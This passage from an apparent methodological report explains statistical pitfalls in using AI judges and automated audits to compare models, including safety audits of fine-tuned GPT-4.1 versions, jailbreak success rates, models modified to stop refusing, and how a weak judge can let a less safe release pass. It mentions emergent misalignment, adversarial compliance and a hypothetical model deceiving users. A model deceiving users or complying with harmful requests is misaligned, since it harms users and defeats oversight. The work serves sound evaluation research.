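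Combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict made a large difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which often changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed. In tests by Wang and colleagues where the model could declare a win, a loss or a tie, this raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

Combining probabilities also makes a judge's verdicts more consistent with one another. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues counted contradictions such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as well as cases in which A tied with B and B with C, but A and C did not tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, combining probabilities reduced the share of five-answer sets with a contradiction from 24.3% to 6.0%. The second kind isn't always an error, because a judge may miss two small differences but detect their sum.

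Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. If answers are easy to produce, the developer can instead show each pair once, with a random half of the items in each order. This removes the average advantage of coming first from the win rate, but the developer can't tell which verdicts depended on the order. When two systems are each compared with the same opponent, they should appear in the same position as each other on each item.

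### Why win rates still need many items

A verdict shows which system won but not by how much, so each item provides little information. Even if every item gives a clear verdict, which was not the case in Zhang and Fan's test, detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 784 items. If two systems are instead each compared with a common opponent and win about half the time, detecting a 5-point difference between their win rates takes twice as many items, unless they tend to win and lose on the same items.

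This is compatible with the high reliability in Anand's experiment. The systems in that experiment won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, so 24 items were enough to rank most of them. With one judge and 30 items, two win rates still had to differ by 19 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

Win rates can hit a ceiling, just as scores do, when the opponent is so weak that two strong systems each beat it on nearly every item. Comparing the two systems directly avoids this but takes more judge calls when there are many systems.

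Win rates can also favour a system with lower average quality. A system that is half a point better on 60 of 100 items and two points worse on the other 40 wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is half a point lower. The win rate doesn't show the size of the losses, which matters most if those 40 are dangerous errors.

### Choosing items that separate systems

Some items contribute almost nothing to a comparison. If five systems all score 4 on an item, that item can't be used to rank them, but an item on which they score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 may be very informative. Designers of human exams have long tested how well each question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, which they call discrimination.

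Anand screened 71 items of four kinds: those with a false premise or an unsafe but plausible request, those that combined several constraints, those with a format or length rule, and those with a checkable fact or calculation. Five systems answered the items, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer twice on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand kept the 38 items on which the variance in scores between systems was at least 1, and used 30 of them in the main experiment.

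The variance between systems was 0.456 on these items, about ten times the 0.044 on MT-Bench. The system-by-item variance also rose, from 0.286 to 0.474, because items that separate systems don't all put them in the same order. The judge-by-system variance implied by the published limits rose about fivefold, from 0.029 to 0.155. As a result, the single-judge limit was higher than MT-Bench's but still lower than Arena-Hard's.

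Finding a large variance between systems on items selected for exactly that could be circular. An item may also have passed the screening because one system happened to give an unusually bad answer. Anand made two checks:

- **Different judges.** GPT-4.1 was not among the judges in the main experiment. If the items reflected only its tastes, they should have worked best with other OpenAI judges. Compared with MT-Bench, the share of variance due to systems was 3.2 times as large with OpenAI judges and 3.8 times as large with Anthropic ones.
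- **Different systems.** Anand split the systems into random halves and ranked the items by how well they separated each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for MT-Bench and 0.55 for Arena-Hard.

These checks suggest that the items can also separate other systems, and can do so with other judges, but they don't show that the items can separate stronger systems. When Anand compared only frontier models, differences between systems made up a smaller share of the variance on the screened items than on MT-Bench. A developer comparing frontier models should therefore screen items with models of similar ability.

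Item design can also remove length bias. Many of the screened items set explicit format or length limits, and the correlation between answer length and score on that set was −0.004, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 on the public sets.

The main risk is that the items no longer represent any real task, which Anand acknowledges about this set. Suppose one model is one point better on 10% of users' requests, and another is 0.2 points better on the remaining 90%. The second model is better by 0.08 points on average. If screening keeps only the 10% with large differences, the first model will lead by one point, and adding more screened items will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

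Weighting can reduce this risk. The developer can start with a random sample of real requests, oversample the informative kinds, and reduce their weight in the average by the same factor. Without these weights, a result on screened items shows that two systems differ, but not which one would serve users better.

### Gains and risks of each choice

| Choice | What it can improve | What it may distort or cost |
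|---|---|---|
| Wider scale | Records smaller differences if the judge uses the extra steps | The best range varies by judge and task, and scores from different scales aren't comparable |
| Average over score probabilities | Breaks ties using real information and removes random noise | Includes the judge's preference for certain numbers, and adds little after written reasoning |
| Rubric written for the benchmark | Larger differences between systems and more agreement among judges | Small changes in wording or layout shift many scores |
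| Excellent reference answer | Closer agreement with human scores | Errors in the reference affect every judge, and good but different answers may lose marks |
| Pairwise comparison | Much less disagreement among judges about systems | Ignores the size of differences and gives no absolute score |
| Both orders | Removes the average advantage of coming first | Doubles the judge calls |
| Screened items | Larger differences between systems | Can exaggerate or reverse the difference in real use |

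## Can judge scores show that a small change made a model safer?

Small changes in safety are harder to measure than small changes in quality. A leading model's answers are nearly always harmless, so a judge gives most of them the best score or one close to it, and two versions of a model tie on most items. Serious failures are rare, so a few transcripts can decide a comparison. Developers also often want to know only that a change, such as retraining a model to write better code, hasn't made the model less safe, and an ordinary significance test doesn't answer that question.

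### What could 1,500 audits detect?

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether filtering training data makes a model safer. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and prepared four training sets. The first contained all the conversations and the second contained a random half. For the third, a language model removed suspect conversations unaided, and for the fourth it did so with forecasts of which bad behaviours the data would cause. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on each set.

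They used Petri, the automated audit introduced in the first section, to compare the results. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and the auditor, which plays the user and sets up each scenario. The audit had 100 starting instructions for each of 15 failure modes, or kinds of bad behaviour, so each version went through 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns. The judge scored how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

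| Version of GPT-4.1 | Conversations in training set | Mean score | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.82 | – |
| Unfiltered | 1,000 | 2.95 | +0.13 |
| Filtered without forecasts | 891 | 2.94 | +0.12 |
| Filtered with forecasts | 756 | 2.91 | +0.09 |
| Random half | 500 | 3.04 | +0.21 |

The researchers tested every version with the same 1,500 starting instructions, so they could compare scores instruction by instruction. This pairing probably removes less noise than it would with fixed questions, because the auditor reacts to each reply and conversations that begin alike soon differ.

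Chen and colleagues first calculated error bars as if the 1,500 differences were independent, but scores for the same failure mode tend to be correlated. When they resampled whole failure modes instead, the intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. The interval for the version filtered with forecasts ran from −0.20 to 0.40, and none of the four versions differed significantly from the original. With the narrower intervals, the increases of 0.13 and 0.21 would probably have looked significant.

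Intervals that much wider mean the 1,500 conversations carried about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. A correlation of only 0.06 to 0.10 between differences in the same failure mode is enough to cause this, by the design-effect formula given earlier. The audit needs more failure modes, because even an unlimited number of instructions for the same 15 would narrow the intervals by only 4% to 7%. A developer who cares only about these 15 could use the narrower intervals, but couldn't then claim anything about bad behaviour in general.

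The trained versions are easier to compare with one another than with the original, probably because training on similar conversations changed them all in similar ways. The version filtered with forecasts scored 0.12 points lower than the random-half version, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.01. It also scored 0.04 lower than the unfiltered version and 0.03 lower than the version filtered without forecasts, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The researchers therefore claim an advantage only over the random-half version.

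Even that advantage is uncertain. Resampling only 15 failure modes, like resampling only a few judges, gives an interval that is slightly too narrow. A t interval with the same standard error, adjusted for the small number of failure modes, would run from about −0.26 to 0.02, which includes zero. The random half also contained far fewer conversations, so the difference may come from the amount of data rather than the filtering.

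Chen and colleagues checked this second possibility with a multiple-choice test of misalignment. For GPT-4.1, misalignment rose less after deleting 244 random conversations than after deleting the 244 that the filter chose using forecasts. The filter did better than random deletion for two other models, and a fourth had almost no misalignment to remove.

The result also depended on audit length. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the version filtered with forecasts scored 0.31 above the original, and the unfiltered version scored 0.26 above it. Some versions had fewer usable conversations in this shorter audit, so the researchers interpreted the result as showing no benefit from filtering, rather than harm.

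### When does a safety ranking depend on the judge?

Changing the judge can reverse a safety ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test of how often two models complied with harmful requests under adversarial pressure. With a rule-based judge, the failure rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If one judge were simply more lenient, both rates would have moved in the same direction, so the difference between the judges must have depended on the model.

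A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still report a false difference between them if it makes different kinds of errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

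Sometimes a safety score is misleading because the test items are flawed. One published test included ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers borderline or allowed requests like these gets a worse safety score without being less safe, and a more accurate judge wouldn't fix that.

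*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The outputs came from four open-weight models under adversarial testing, and an automatic judge had already flagged them all as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%). The paper also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. One judge's accuracy on answers to unaltered requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model, so its errors could distort a comparison of the two.

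These figures describe hard cases, because the researchers labelled only outputs that one judge had flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. The researchers also can't tell how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. But flagged outputs are the ones counted in a reported failure rate. In one comparison of testing methods, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. A panel of judges would not have solved the problem, because on several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

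### Why are some comparisons stable?

Some safety comparisons hardly depend on the judge. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit can tell ordinary Qwen models from versions modified to no longer refuse harmful requests. It used Petri's "concerning" score with every combination of two judges and two auditors, and ran each audit ten times. When one run of each version is picked at random, the modified version has the worse score at least 99% of the time. The ranking was stable because the versions differed so much. For one model, the gap was more than 3.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is at least 16 times as large as any difference from the original model in the *Alignment Forecasting* audit's 30-turn conversations.

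Petri's other scores were less useful for comparison. Of its 38 default scores, 13 never registered anything in this test, and another eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts. If nearly every transcript gets the lowest score, the average can't show that a model improved, and it can show that a model got worse only if the behaviour becomes common enough to appear in the sample.

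Gautam and colleagues argue that judges differ mostly in leniency, which largely cancels when comparing models. They did not measure how much cancels, and the argument does not cover very weak judges. In SimpleAudit, their auditing tool, the smallest judge rated 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had called serious as minor or harmless. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it judged them again.

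The choice of auditor affects the measured differences between models. When GPT-5 played the auditor in SimpleAudit, it pushed all the ordinary models towards failure, which compressed their scores into a narrow band and nearly eliminated the differences between them. An auditor that is too weak applies so little pressure that the models have few chances to fail. Because the scores depend on how hard the auditor pushes, they do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

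Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight chatbots 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score how evasive or censored each answer was. On the 10-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 on its developer's own site typically scored 6 or 7 points worse than the other chatbots, depending on the judge. It did not stand out on questions about American politics. Both judges and all four scales (2, 4, 7 and 10 points) led to the same conclusions, even though the judges' agreement on individual answers was as low as 0.37 (weighted kappa).

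Part of this stability comes from Arbabi and Kerschbaum's use of the median difference across questions, which may not move when scores change on only a minority of them. If a chatbot began to evade 30% of the questions, the median difference could stay at zero with either judge and on any scale. The median is therefore useful for detecting a systematic policy but poorly suited to detecting a small or occasional loss of safety.

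### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

In a small or noisy test, even a large decline in safety can fail to reach statistical significance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They looked for the last saved copy of each model that was not significantly less aligned than a copy trained on secure code, and treated that copy as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 720 sentence completions per model for alignment, from 0 to 10.

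This rule favours weak tests, because the fewer completions the judge scores, the longer a developer can train before a decline becomes significant. Results from the end of training show that the rule can mislead. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse after training on insecure code than on secure code. That difference was not significant, although a smaller one of 1.02 points for Qwen3-235B, also a decline, was highly significant (p < 0.001). If the interval for the DeepSeek model is symmetric and includes zero, it must extend to a decline of at least 2.7 points.

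The evidence is better for some saved copies. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the measured difference stayed near zero up to the last copy that Schreiber and Goldstein considered safe. A developer still needs the interval to know how large a decline the data rule out.

### How can a developer show that a change did no harm?

A non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of the equivalence test described earlier, requires the developer to show that a change did not reduce safety by an unacceptable amount. Before seeing any scores, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable decline in safety. The new version passes only if the data rule out a decline as large as the margin. At the one-sided 5% level, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the decline must be below the margin.

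If the two versions are in fact equally safe, the number of items needed is

n = (z(α) + z(β))² × SD² / margin²

where SD is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. For a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of 0.1 points, the test takes 6.18 × 2.25 / 0.01, or about 1,392 items. A margin of 0.2 would take about 348.

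The number of items needed also depends on the true difference. About 619 are enough if the new version is 0.05 points safer, but the test needs about 5,565 if it is 0.05 points less safe, which is still within the margin.

The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree, again with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of 0.1. Higher scores are worse.

| Items | Measured decline in safety | Upper end of 90% interval | Ordinary two-sided test | Non-inferiority test |
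|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.27 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 1,392 | 0.02 | 0.09 | No significant difference | Passes |
| 1,392 | 0.05 | 0.12 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Significantly less safe | Passes |

The last row is consistent because, with 5,000 items, the evaluation can show both that safety declined and that the decline was smaller than the margin.

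The Petri audit of GPT-4.1 was too imprecise for a margin of 0.1. For the version filtered with forecasts, the upper end of the 90% interval is about 0.34, so the audit can rule out only declines larger than that. An audit with the same variation between failure modes would need about 217 of them, instead of 15, to have 80% power for a margin of 0.1.

Choosing the margin is a judgement about harm, but data can inform it. In their multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues measured how far each model's scores drifted after training on harmless material such as questions about astronomy. They counted an increase as misalignment only if it was significant and larger than this drift. A margin far below the usual drift would rule out most updates trained on harmless material. But the usual drift isn't necessarily acceptable, since training on harmless material can also make a model less safe.

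### When a poor judge makes a model look safe

A poor judge usually makes it harder to show that one model is better than another, but it can make it easier to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the new version is 0.2 points less safe on the human scale, but the judge compresses differences to 0.4 of their true size. The expected decline in the judge's scores is then 0.08, so with enough items the new version will pass a test with a margin of 0.1 on the judge's scale. If a judge gave every transcript a 1, all the differences would be zero and every model would pass.

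A developer can guard against this by including a version that is known to be less safe. If the judge can't distinguish it from the original, a pass for the new version is uninformative. The modified models that Gautam and colleagues used could serve as the less safe version, but they were so much worse that almost any judge would detect the difference. A better check would use a version that people rate as worse by about the size of the margin.

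An average can also hide a rare but serious problem. Suppose a change causes a model to deceive users in 1% of conversations, and the judge correctly gives those conversations a 9 instead of a 1. The average rises by only 0.08 points, which is within the margin.

Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of severe failures separately from the average. They compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on Norwegian test scenarios. On the scenarios about language, the largest Borealis model's average was 1.6 points better (out of 100) than that of the Gemma model of the same size, but its rate of severe failures was 3.8 percentage points higher. Both differences are small enough that they may be noise, but the average alone would have hidden the conflict between them.

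### What does it mean to find no failures?

If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. At a 1% rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the data don't rule that rate out at the usual level. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

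The trials have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the model either always or never fails in a given scenario, they amount to 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 9.5% of scenarios.

The limit also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 60% of them, zero flags in 300 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

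Small counts make it just as hard to show an improvement. If the old version failed in 3 of 300 trials and the new one in none, the difference is not significant (p = 0.25); the old version would have needed at least six failures for it to be significant. Even with a perfect judge, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,700 trials per version.

Developers also have to count failures the same way for both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison of two adversarial testing methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first figure came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response per request. If a model fails 1% of the time on a given request, the chance of at least one failure in 392 responses is 98%. Both figures may be useful, but the gap between them doesn't show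 which method is more effective.

If the judge flags 50 of 10,000 transcripts, people can read all 50 and remove the false alarms with little effort. Missed failures are harder to find. If people confirm 10 of the 50 flags, then read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find no failures, up to about 1% of the 9,950 unflagged transcripts could still be failures. That is nearly 100 transcripts, about ten times the number confirmed. When the behaviour is rare, a small random check can't establish that the judge misses few cases. Testing the judge on known examples of the behaviour is more efficient, provided they resemble what the model would really do.

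### Comparing one release with the next

Safety scores from successive releases are comparable only if the test stayed the same. As with the essay scores described earlier, a new version of the judge can make an unchanged model appear to change. The developer can correct for this by rescoring the old transcripts with the new judge. If the auditor is new, the developer has to run the old model through the audit again, because the new auditor would have held different conversations with it.

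Gautam and colleagues list what a safety comparison should disclose, including the scenarios, the rubric, the maximum conversation length, the number of reruns, and the versions of the judge and auditor. It should also give the uncertainty in the difference between models, which reruns alone don't fully measure. In their results, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored 1.4 points out of 100 higher than the 12-billion-parameter one, with an interval of about −3 to 6 based on the variation between ten runs. That interval already leaves open which model is safer, and a claim about other scenarios would need a wider one because all the runs used the same 36 scenarios.

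Small declines can also accumulate across releases. If each of ten releases is 0.09 points less safe than the one before, each can pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1 while the total decline reaches 0.9. To prevent this, a developer can also compare every release with one fixed earlier model, using the same margin each time.
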